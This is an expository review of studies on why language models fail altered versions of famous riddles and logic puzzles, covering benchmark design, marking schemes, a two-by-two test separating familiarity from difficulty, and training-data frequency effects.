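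Many of the picture puzzles use well-known optical illusions. GPT-4.5 got 91 per cent of the originals right but only 18 per cent of the altered ones, while Amazon's Nova Pro got 60 and 52 per cent. The researchers found that the OpenAI models with the largest drops were much more likely to name the famous illusion a picture came from. Recognising the source helped them with the original but misled them when the picture or question had changed. Knowing a riddle by heart seems to have had the same effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

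The researchers picked originals that leading models could already solve, which enlarges the gap, but they did not pick altered versions for being ones the models failed. Choosing the originals this way would cause some drop by itself, since any new set of questions is likely to include a few that the models get wrong. It is unlikely to explain a drop of 52 points on questions that are mostly at primary school level.

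### Changed numbers and changed words

Yan and colleagues did not allow changes to the numbers alone in RoR-Bench, because they assumed that models handle new numbers well. Yet changing only a number produces the error about feathers and bricks.

The two can be reconciled if changing a number causes errors only where the training text hardly ever varies it. A textbook exercise about a car's speed uses the same method whether the speed is 30 or 60 km/h. The training text contains thousands of such exercises with different figures and answers, so a model that had memorised one answer would usually be wrong, and training favours learning the method. The feathers riddle gives no such practice, because its weights are nearly always equal.

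In Fascendini and colleagues' set, two pairs change only a number, five change a number and some wording, and the rest change only words. In the first number-only pair, the original riddle has two fathers and two sons catch three fish and get one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, so there are four people. In the second, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, and one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket too. The altered version has five people, so one egg is left over. The paper's tables give results by model, not by pair, so they do not show whether changed numbers mislead models more or less than changed words.

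None of the 30 pairs involves weights. The closest questions are in less formal collections. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a collection of altered riddles and thought experiments, many sent in by internet users, includes two about weight. One compares a kilogram of feathers with a pound of steel. Both numbers are still one, but the units now differ. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the feathers are heavier. The other compares a kilogram of steel with a single feather.

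According to cpldcpu, large models seem to solve the question about the kilogram and the pound, but many smaller ones miss the difference. This is an impression rather than a measured rate. The smaller models may be following the riddle's wording, or they may be poor at converting units. The question about the single feather would better distinguish these explanations, because it requires no conversion. cpldcpu also observed that models had steadily improved on the collection, especially once OpenAI's o1 models began to reason before answering.

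Williams and Huckle's question about water, bricks, feathers and air differs from the familiar riddle in its numbers, its materials and its four options, so we can't tell from GPT-4 Turbo's choice of the bricks which change caused the error. They classified the question as popular science, with others about common misconceptions, rather than with the puzzles that imitate well-known ones.

These studies show that models often fail when someone alters a familiar puzzle, but none of them tests the riddle about two pounds of bricks and one pound of feathers over repeated runs and compares its failure rate with that of a matched original.

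### What counts as a right answer

These percentages depend on the marking scheme. Fascendini and colleagues announced in advance that they would accept one answer per question. When they read the replies, they found that some questions had other valid answers, so they drew up a second, permissive key, which they used for the main figures.

In the altered cowboy riddle, the intended answer is that Sunday plus one night is Monday. The permissive key also accepts that the horse is named Sunday and left on a Monday, because nothing in the question rules it out. A model that repeats the stock answer therefore gets full marks, even though the experiment was meant to detect that behaviour. About five in every 100 replies to altered riddles used a trick like this and still counted as right.

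The researchers changed their marking scheme after seeing the data, which often favours the result hoped for, but here the change worked against it. In a regression comparing original and altered versions of the same riddle, the odds ratio for the models was about 14 with strict marking and about 11 with permissive marking. Both are larger than the 5.5 calculated from the averages because the regression allows for some riddles being harder than others. For people, strict marking lowers the score on originals from 50.5 to 36.7 per cent, but the score on altered riddles only from 80.5 to 77.4 per cent. Under both marking schemes, the models did worse on altered riddles than on originals and people did better.

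Removing a trick can also leave a question with no single correct answer. The well-known answer to "What is full of holes and can still hold water?" is a sponge. The altered version asks for something that is not full of holes, so a bucket, a cup or a bathtub will do. For such questions the answer key gives a criterion, and the marker has to decide whether the reply meets it. Most of the 30 originals are trick questions, but the researchers class the intended answers to five of them as literal. These include the sponge and a kitten, the answer to what looks and acts like a cat but isn't one.

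Translation can also make a riddle ambiguous. In one altered puzzle in RoR-Bench, two cars set off from different cities in opposite directions, and the answer is that they never meet. The Chinese wording says they drive back to back. When Yan and colleagues tried an English version, GPT-4.5 correctly pointed out that a car driving east and a car driving west are also going in opposite directions when they approach each other.

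Both studies used a language model to mark the answers, and that model might share the weakness being tested. Yan and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-4o, which scored only 21 per cent when it took the altered text puzzles itself. Even when given the correct answer, it tended to dispute the puzzle, so they had to instruct it not to question the answer key. That instruction makes marking much easier, because the model only has to compare two answers.

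Fascendini and colleagues had a person independently mark 240 replies and compared the results with those of their automated marker. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two markers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.93 for whether an answer was right or wrong, and between 0.81 and 0.83 for whether the approach was inventive or literal. Marking errors on that scale could shift a score by a few points but could not create a gap of 34 points.

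Williams and Huckle marked replies by hand and gave partial credit. A reply with the right answer but faulty reasoning scored 60 per cent, and one that included both right and wrong answers could score 40 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 38 per cent, and Gemini 1.0 Pro the lowest, 16 per cent. Because of the partial credit, these averages are not the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, and they aren't comparable with the scores from the other two studies.

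### How the questions were chosen

In an early attempt to measure such failures, Williams and Huckle tested seven models on 30 questions in April 2024. They kept a question only if at least one of the models got it wrong. If each model had a 99 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of the seven failed would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7 per cent, so the question would probably be left out. If each model had a 50 per cent chance, the question would be included more than 99 per cent of the time. A set built this way shows that some questions are easy for people and hard for models, but it is a poor guide to how often models fail on such questions in general.

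The set also doesn't include the original versions of its altered puzzles, and only one of its six categories consists of altered puzzles. The others cover topics such as counting, directions and family relations. The human comparison comes from 14 people who took an online quiz and averaged 86 per cent.

Santilli, in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong by Sean Williams and James Huckle*, objects that many of the questions are subjective or have several good answers. One asks for a sentence without any word that appears in the Bible, which plenty of people would get wrong. Another asks for the best way to find the fastest of six horses. Williams and Huckle found that GPT-4 Turbo's average score rose from 38 to 52 per cent when the model could first ask clarifying questions and get answers. Some questions may have been unclear, or the answers may have given hints.

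They set the temperature to zero, so their scores reflect each model's most likely reply to one exact wording. A slight change in context may change the reply. Pedro (2025), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations*, asked a voice version of GPT-4o one of their questions: if Sally has three brothers and each brother has two sisters, how many sisters does Sally have? The model wrongly answered two after an exchange of greetings, but correctly answered one when there were no greetings. Two conversations are too few to show that the greetings caused the error.

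All of these scores are imprecise because they come from a small set of questions. Williams and Huckle give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 55 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo's score of 38 per cent. Running the same 30 questions more often would not narrow the interval much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of questions.

The same holds for the 30 pairs in Fascendini and colleagues' experiment, despite its ten runs per question. Their regression puts Claude Opus 4.6 between 20 and 43 per cent on altered riddles and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 85 and 95, a difference too large to be explained by which riddles were chosen. GPT-5.4, at 31 to 57 per cent, and GPT-4.1, at 33 to 60, are too close to rank. Researchers would need more riddles to find out whether OpenAI's newer model handles altered ones any better than its older one.

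## Separating familiarity from difficulty

A model may do worse on an altered riddle than on the original because the altered riddle is harder. People in Fascendini and colleagues' experiment found the altered versions easier, which makes this explanation less likely. But a question that is easy for people can still be hard for a model, and the altered puzzles in RoR-Bench need a different method from the originals. A more direct check is to reword the altered question so it no longer resembles the riddle. If the model then answers correctly, the question was not too hard for it.

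### The two-by-two test

Combining familiar or unfamiliar wording with the original or the altered structure gives four questions. For feathers and bricks, they could be:

| | Equal weights (original) | Unequal weights (altered) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Which weighs more, a pound of feathers or a pound of bricks? | Which weighs more, a pound of feathers or two pounds of bricks? |
| Unfamiliar wording | One shelf holds a pound of cork and another holds a pound of zinc. Which shelf carries the heavier load? | One shelf holds a pound of cork and another holds two pounds of zinc. Which shelf carries the heavier load? |

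The questions about shelves disguise the riddle by changing the form of the sentence as well as the materials, in case a model has memorised the riddle's template. An experimenter should also ask the altered questions with two pounds of feathers or cork, so that picking the heavier-sounding material gives the wrong answer.

Dataset bias, inability and slip repair predict the following answers:

| Question | Dataset bias | Inability | Slip repair |
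|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar original | Right, from the wording | Right, from memory | Right, with nothing to repair |
| Familiar altered | Often "the same" | Often wrong, probably "the same" | Often "the same", as the answer to the question it thinks was meant |
| Disguised original | Right, by comparing the weights | Often wrong | Right, by comparing the weights |
| Disguised altered | Right, by comparing the weights | Wrong about as often as on the familiar altered riddle | Right, with no famous question to restore |

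Only the inability explanation predicts frequent errors on the disguised questions. The dataset bias and slip repair explanations predict the same pattern of right and wrong answers in all four cells, so the test can't distinguish between them.

The four scores also show how much each factor contributes. If A is a model's accuracy, the gap between the familiar original and the familiar altered riddle has three parts:

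gap = help + harm + difficulty

help = A(familiar original) − A(disguised original)

harm = A(disguised altered) − A(familiar altered)

difficulty = A(disguised original) − A(disguised altered)

Help is how much familiar wording raises a model's score on the original riddle, and harm is how much it lowers the score on the altered version. Difficulty is the gap between the two scores that remains when neither version sounds familiar.

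An experimenter who asked only the two familiar questions could not distinguish between the following two invented models, which fail for different reasons. The first scores 95 per cent on the familiar original, 50 on the familiar altered riddle, 90 on the disguised original and 85 on the disguised altered one. The gap of 45 points between its familiar scores consists of 5 points of help, 35 of harm and 5 of difficulty. This model can compare weights, but the familiar wording leads it to wrong answers. The second model scores 95, 50, 55 and 50. Its gap is also 45 points, but 40 are help, none are harm and 5 are difficulty. It can't compare weights reliably and only remembered the answer to the original.

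A disguise may also make a question harder, for example by adding a longer story. If it lowers both disguised scores by the same amount, the measured help will be too high and the measured harm too low. A positive harm score is therefore good evidence against inability, but a large help score may be partly due to awkward new wording.

Wu and colleagues tried to match their altered tasks to the usual ones in difficulty, which should keep the difficulty term small. Their eleven tasks included a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the usual ones. The models had some general skill, but part of their success depended on the usual conditions. The size of that part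 is uncertain because the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the tasks were equally hard.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Another approach is to make the altered puzzle much easier than the original, so that the change in difficulty should help the model. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) takes 97 well-known logic puzzles and edits each slightly so that its answer is obvious.

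One of the originals describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two counts by 0 or 3. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must reach zero, so the difference between them must start as a multiple of three, but here the differences are 2, 2 and 4. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon.

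All ten models tested on the full set did worse on the trivial versions. GPT-4o fell from 75 to 20 per cent, o1 from 87 to 60, and o3, a later reasoning model from OpenAI, from 88 to 74. Difficulty does not easily explain these drops, since the trivial versions require far less reasoning.

For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also made a disguised version of the trivial puzzle. In one of these, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet a rival. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the harm, which is the score on the disguised puzzles minus the score on the altered ones.

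| Model | Original | Altered | Disguised altered | Harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

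All nine models did better when the trivial puzzle no longer sounded like the famous one, though o3 gained only about three questions, worth 1.6 points each. The average gain was about 11 points, or two thirds of the 16-point average gap between original and altered puzzles. A lack of reasoning ability wouldn't explain this gain, because the disguised puzzle requires the same reasoning.

The wrong answers also often contain reasoning from the original puzzles. Four people read each model's solutions and noted any assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. They found such material in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. For GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about four in five wrong answers contained it.

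One example is the Linda problem, which describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is the bank teller, since adding a condition can't make something more probable. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. The model o1 named the famous problem, explained the rule about added conditions, and wrongly chose the bank teller.

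Sometimes the borrowed reasoning led to a right answer. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 worked through the usual proof of impossibility, found that it no longer applied and answered that all the chameleons could become maroon. It never described a series of meetings that would make this happen, so it hadn't proved its answer.

The way Malek and colleagues chose their questions probably makes the harm look larger than it is. The puzzle writers had to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer to each altered puzzle, and try another edit if the models did not. For the disguised versions, o1 or a Gemini Flash model rewrote the altered puzzle, and the researchers asked for another rewrite if the model could not solve the result. This process favoured altered puzzles that fooled models and disguised puzzles that models could solve, so the 11 points are better evidence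 that the harm exists than of its usual size.

Familiarity also leaves many errors unexplained. Even after this selection, the models got only 62 per cent of the disguised puzzles right on average, though the answers were supposed to be obvious. They may have recognised some of the famous puzzles through the disguise, or been unable to answer some of the questions reliably in any wording.

### Famous puzzles in new words

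Malek and colleagues did not disguise the original puzzles, so their scores can't show how much familiar wording helps. Other researchers have tested this by keeping a famous puzzle's logic and changing its words.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, changed words in well-known problems to test models for what they call token bias. A model has this bias if its answers shift in a predictable direction when the wording of a problem is systematically changed but the logic stays the same. One problem was to find the fastest of 25 horses in as few races as possible when only a few can run at once. The researchers replaced the horses with bunnies or other animals, and in another condition also changed the numbers. GPT-4 and Claude both did significantly worse.

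To test for significance, they compared answers in matched pairs. Pairs that the model gets right both times or wrong both times say nothing about the effect of the wording, so the test uses only the others:

z = (b − a) / √(a + b)

Here *a* is the number of pairs in which the model answers only the original correctly, and *b* is the number in which it answers only the changed version correctly. If *a* were 20 and *b* were 5, z would be −3. If wording made no difference, a value at least that far from zero would occur about three times in a thousand.

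Such results are evidence that wording affects a model's answers, but they do not show how the model reached its correct ones. With enough pairs, the test can detect a small effect of wording even in a model that solves most of the changed problems. Jiang and colleagues therefore go further than the test supports when they treat such results as evidence that the models are not "genuine reasoners".

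An experiment with logic grids shows the size of the effect more clearly. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) used the Einstein and Zebra puzzles, whose solutions appear on many websites. The solver uses clues such as "the dog-owner drinks coffee" to place 25 items in a five-by-five grid. Placing the items at random within the correct rows fills 20 per cent of the cells correctly on average.

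The researchers reduced each clue to its logical form and put new words into it. In some versions they replaced one to five whole categories, such as swapping drinks for hobbies. In others they kept the categories and replaced each item with another of the same kind, such as yellow with azure. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced all five categories, or every item within the original categories, both models did about as well as chance.

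In the two-by-two test's terms, almost the entire score on the original was help from familiarity. Clumsy rewording doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lower scores on the disguised puzzles. When Beyer and Reed only put the Zebra puzzle's clues into more uniform sentences, most models did better than on the web version. They also wrote thousands of new puzzles, and openly available models did about as well on the disguised puzzles as on new ones of the same size. Beyer and Reed did not test the GPT models on the new puzzles.

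If GPT-4o failed the Einstein puzzle after a clue was altered, inability would be enough to explain the failure, because the model could not solve the puzzle without the familiar words. Inability is unlikely to explain a failure on the feathers riddle, which only requires comparing one with two. A large drop in accuracy from the original to the altered version is therefore weaker evidence that familiarity caused the errors if the original puzzle is hard.

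Newer models still benefit from familiar wording. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested sixteen configurations of models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without written-out reasoning. Nearly all solved the classic probability paradoxes, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. When the researchers retold the paradoxes in other settings, scores fell by more than 20 per cent on average. The largest drops were mostly in models without written-out reasoning.

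The same study found a larger difference between textbook exercises, on which the models averaged 96 per cent, and a set of counterintuitive problems, on which they averaged 59 per cent. But the two sets contained different problems, so this difference combines the effects of familiarity and difficulty. Retelling a paradox can also change its difficulty. The researchers left a version of the two-envelope paradox out of the comparison because their changes had made it harder.

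### When a model recognises the source

Models can also recognize a puzzle despite its disguise. Avena and colleagues found that stronger models sometimes named the famous problem behind a retold version. The same happened when the river-crossing puzzle was rewritten in letters. Changing the nouns removes some clues to a puzzle's identity, but the number of doors, the order of events and the closing question can still reveal it.

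A poor disguise makes familiarity seem less important than it is, because the model may still recognise the riddle. On a disguised original, it can then use the answer it remembers, so its score stays high and familiarity seems to help less than it does. On a disguised altered riddle, the remembered answer still misleads it, so its score stays low and familiarity also seems to do less harm than it does. If a model failed the question about cork and zinc because it had recognised the feathers riddle, it would look as if the model couldn't solve the problem.

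One problem in Avena and colleagues' set illustrates this. It keeps the three doors and the host of the Monty Hall problem, with a car behind one door and sheep behind the other two. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay to get it back. After the contestant chooses a door, the host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other two to reveal a sheep, picking at random if both hide one. The revealed sheep is the ordinary one. The solver must decide whether the contestant should switch doors.

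In the usual problem, switching wins the car two times out of three. Here the contestant should stay, as the three possible first choices show:

- The contestant chose the valuable sheep (probability 1/3). The host has to show the ordinary sheep, and staying wins.
- The contestant chose the ordinary sheep (probability 1/3). The host has to show the valuable one, which did not happen.
- The contestant chose the car (probability 1/3). The host shows the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives 1/6, and switching wins.

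The chance that staying wins is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. Several models still recommended switching. The new story changed the right answer but kept enough of the famous problem to prompt its stock answer. This is a single problem, and it takes more work than comparing two weights, so some of the models may have miscalculated. It also seems to be part of the comparison between classic and retold paradoxes. If so, the average fall of more than 20 per cent reflects some harm from familiarity as well as its help.

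Disguising only part of a puzzle can be informative if each part of the answer is scored separately. When Beyer and Reed replaced only some of the categories in grid puzzles, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. The clues link all the rows, so a solver working from them would have no reason to find the unchanged rows easier. The model most likely remembered part of the published solution.

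For the feathers riddle, an experimenter could ask each model in a separate conversation whether the question about the shelves resembles a known riddle, then compare the scores of models that identify the riddle with the scores of those that don't. The riddle may still influence a model that doesn't identify it, so this test would catch only the most obvious cases.

### Puzzles on which familiarity matters less

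Some newer models do almost as well without the familiar story. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) filled all four cells of the test with puzzles about what people can deduce from one another's answers.

The best-known of these is the muddy children puzzle. Each child can see every forehead except their own, and their father announces that at least one child is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. Suppose two are. Neither knows in the first round, because each sees one muddy forehead, which is enough to explain the announcement. But a lone muddy child would have seen none and known at once, so when neither answers, both realise in the second round that there must be two. In general, if *k* children are muddy and the father says that at least *q* are, the muddy ones find out in round *k* − *q* + 1.

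To make the wording unfamiliar, the researchers invented four stories with the same logic, including one about gymnasts who know who else has reached an Olympic final. To alter the structure, they let each person see only a random selection of the others, so the formula no longer works and a solver has to list the possible combinations and rule them out one by one. Each story had 100 puzzles per structure. The table shows scores averaged over the puzzles whose answer was yes and those whose answer was no, with 1 as a perfect score.

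| Model | Familiar original | Familiar altered | Disguised original | Disguised altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.08 |

Familiar wording barely helped on the original puzzles. On the altered puzzles, the harm from familiar wording ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5, which did better when the puzzle had a new story, to −0.19 for GPT-5-nano, which did worse. Difficulty was the largest part of the gap for all four models, and accounted for 0.44 of GPT-5's gap of 0.66. Dataset bias can explain why GPT-5 scored better on the new stories, but not why it still failed so many of them.

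The finding that a new story barely lowers accuracy applies only to models that could already solve the familiar muddy children puzzle. Gabay and colleagues tested nine models and left five out of the main comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6, because they scored between 46 and 52 per cent on that puzzle, where guessing yes or no would give 50. The prompt asked for the answer before any explanation, which may have hurt models that didn't work through the puzzle first.

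The researchers suggest that the four successful models match a new story to a familiar type of puzzle and apply its usual solution, rather than reasoning from first principles. They think this stops working when people can't see everyone else. If so, the disguise changed the wording but left the familiar pattern in place. As support, they point out that a solver could use the same process of elimination for both structures.

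But that procedure takes much more work when no formula shortens it. In the altered puzzles there are ten people, of whom at least eight have the status in question, so a solver starts with 56 possible combinations and has to check what each person could see in every one. Even someone who understood the method perfectly would make more mistakes. The drop may therefore be due to difficulty, and it is weak evidence about riddles whose altered version is easier than the original.

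A question with no famous answer provides a different objection to dataset bias as an explanation. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of numbers, all no greater than seven. GPT-4 was right nearly every time with one pair and almost never with another. Each of these pairs was tried 60 times, so the standard error of each success rate is at most about 6.5 percentage points, and chance can't explain the difference.

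The models could carry out the individual steps but had trouble with the combination of steps in the original question. When the same description ended by asking how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1, they did well with all four pairs of numbers. They also did well when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, or how many siblings Alice has.

GPT-4 could solve the problem with some numbers, so this result doesn't fit simple inability. A model's ability may depend on details that don't affect the logic. The result doesn't fit simple dataset bias either, because the question wasn't based on a well-known riddle with a fixed answer. Dataset bias might still explain it if some pairs of numbers fit patterns in the training text better than others, but this would need a separate test.

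Familiarity seems to have affected accuracy once the problem was published in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, answered the published version almost perfectly, even when Bob replaced Alice. Its accuracy collapsed on a similar version with both Alice and Bob, which had not been public before the model's release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem was in its training data, and another model showed the same pattern in a fine-tuning experiment. Reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on later versions, but the accuracy of most still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. DeepSeek-R1 was right 59 per cent of the time on a version about friends instead of siblings.

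An experiment on the feathers riddle should use several pairs of weights and test each pair in both familiar and unfamiliar wording. If the question about bricks always used one and two pounds while the question about zinc used three and five, a difference in scores might come from the numbers rather than the wording.

School arithmetic shows less of this sensitivity. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the numbers in problems from the widely used GSM8K collection or adds irrelevant information. Malek and colleagues cite it as evidence that both kinds of change lower accuracy. But Nezhurina and colleagues see no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models, because models such as GPT-4o handled the changed problems well.

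Small drops on such tests can also be due to chance. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving each problem, its scores on two separate sets of 100 problems will often differ by four points. Adding irrelevant information can make a problem harder as well as less familiar, so a drop in scores may not be due to unfamiliarity alone. Changing only the numbers is a cleaner test of familiarity. If dataset bias causes the errors, this change should do little damage in school arithmetic, where the numbers vary widely anyway.

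## Measuring and changing what the model has memorised

Rewording a riddle can show that familiar wording changes a model's answer. The dataset-bias account is the further claim that the wording has this effect because of the training text. Researchers can test this claim by counting what the training text contains, training models on text they have chosen, or finding a remembered answer inside a model and making it weaker or stronger.

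### Counting riddles in the training text

Some models were trained on public text that outsiders can search. The Pythia models, for example, were trained on the Pile, a collection of 210 million documents. Researchers have used the Pile and C4, a public collection of web pages, to estimate what is common in the unpublished training text of models such as GPT-4.

A researcher could estimate how often the feathers riddle appears in the Pile by searching for passages that mention feathers, a unit of weight and a word such as "heavier". Searching for one exact question would miss the versions with lead, iron or kilograms. The researcher would then read a random sample of the passages and note whether the weights are equal and which answer follows, because the memorisation explanation depends on how often "the same" is the right answer as well as on how often the riddle appears.

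Altered riddles are so rare that a sample gives only a rough estimate of their share. If 2 passages in a sample of 400 have unequal weights, the estimate is 0.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 1.8 per cent. A predictor that used only the wording would then favour "the same" by odds of between 55 to 1 and about 1,650 to 1. The Pile is useful here because it dates from 2020, before people began to discuss the chat models' mistake online, so those discussions cannot have weakened the bias in Pythia.

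A count shows only that the regularity exists. Researchers have tested whether such regularities affect answers by comparing a model's accuracy on common and rare versions of the same task.

### Rare tasks and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, mostly ones with a simple rule, such as sorting a list or decoding a cipher. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word would do better when the task is common in web text and when the correct answer is a likely sequence of words, although neither should matter to someone who follows the rule.

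One task was to decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, which internet forums often use to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common in web text as a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with a shift of 13 but only 2 per cent of those with a shift of 2. It got 82 per cent right with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, both of which are common. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

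Sorting gave a similar result. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse. Numbers serve as a control because ascending and descending order are about equally common for them. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order.

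The researchers varied how likely the answer was by starting with 100 sentences from a news site. They replaced some words with improbable ones to make a second set, then shuffled the words of those sentences to make a third, even less likely set. They encoded all three sets with a shift of 13. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which can be written in terms of odds:

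odds of answer A over answer B = (how much likelier A is as text) × (how much better A fits the input)

Suppose the last word of a coded sentence decodes to "owl", where a reader would expect "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely in that place, and the model's decoding favours "owl" by only 100 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for "own". A model that decoded perfectly would rule out "own", however likely that word was in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

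They tested the prediction by changing one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely word. Both models restored the expected word more often than they gave the right one. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". The same can happen with numbers. GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a string of 30, but it also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 is much more common than 29 in web text.

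The one-word changes are the closest of these tests to an altered riddle, but the model has to decode each letter, so it can be unsure what the word is. In the feathers riddle, the word "two" is given in plain text. The cipher results show that likely text can replace a word the model is unsure of, but not that it can override one the model has read clearly. They also fit slip repair, since "owl" looks like a typing error for "own".

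When GPT-4 could not decode a sentence, it often produced a famous saying. With a shift of 10, its replies included the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech. The less able a model is to process the input, the more its answer depends on familiar text, so inability and dataset bias can both contribute to the same error. The comparison in the feathers riddle is easy, so anyone who attributes the error to dataset bias would have to explain the source of the model's uncertainty. It might be uncertainty about whether the question calls for a comparison at all.

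In the follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It handled rare tasks far better than GPT-4 had. For example, GPT-4 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words 76 per cent of the time, but from the second letters only 3 per cent. The reasoning model scored 100 and 99.9 per cent, although it wrote many more hidden tokens for the second-letter version.

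Improbable answers still caused errors. The same model decoded 92 per cent of the cipher sentences when the answer was most likely and 47 per cent when it was least likely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the probability of the text may affect both how the model writes its intermediate steps and how it chooses between lines of reasoning. An altered riddle sets a common task, such as comparing two weights, but the correct answer is improbable after the riddle's wording. It therefore resembles the sentences with improbable answers more than the rare tasks, on which the reasoning model had improved most.

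All these comparisons are limited because common and rare things can differ in other ways. A common cipher, for example, also has more tutorials and worked examples. The odds ratios that Fascendini and colleagues found for well-remembered riddles have the same limitation. The counts also may not match the training text of the model being tested. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, perhaps because its training text had a different mix of documents.

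### Training a model on puzzles

An experimenter who controls a model's training can choose which puzzles become familiar to it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They used knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

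Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would be false, which is impossible for a knight. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Now change Bob's statement to "At least one of us is a knave". If he were lying, there would be no knaves, but he would be one. So he is telling the truth, and Ann is the knave. Changing one statement reverses the answer, much as changing one weight does in the feathers riddle.

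The researchers' program could generate such puzzles for two to eight people and change a statement, or part of one, so that the solution was different. It could also change only the wording, for example by reordering the statements. They then measured memorisation with a score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. A low score can mean that the model solves puzzles reliably or that it hardly solves any, so the score is only informative alongside accuracy.

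A high score doesn't prove memorisation either. A model that had memorised nothing and had a 70 per cent chance of solving each puzzle would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A higher score on the puzzles a model trained on than on new ones of the same kind is better evidence, and Xie and colleagues generally found this difference.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the existing models further on a small, specialised set of examples. Both models trained on 1,000 puzzles for each number of people from three to eight, some with only the answers and some with written-out reasoning. GPT-4o-mini learned to answer almost all of the training puzzles with three or five people. On eight-person training puzzles, the memorisation score reached about 0.5, so on roughly half of them the model answered the original puzzle correctly but a slightly changed version incorrectly.

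Changes to the logic raised the score more than changes to the wording. This would happen if the models remembered answers, because a remembered answer stays correct when the puzzle is reworded but not when one of its statements is changed. It would also happen if the models understood rewordings well but reasoned poorly, which is closer to the researchers' interpretation.

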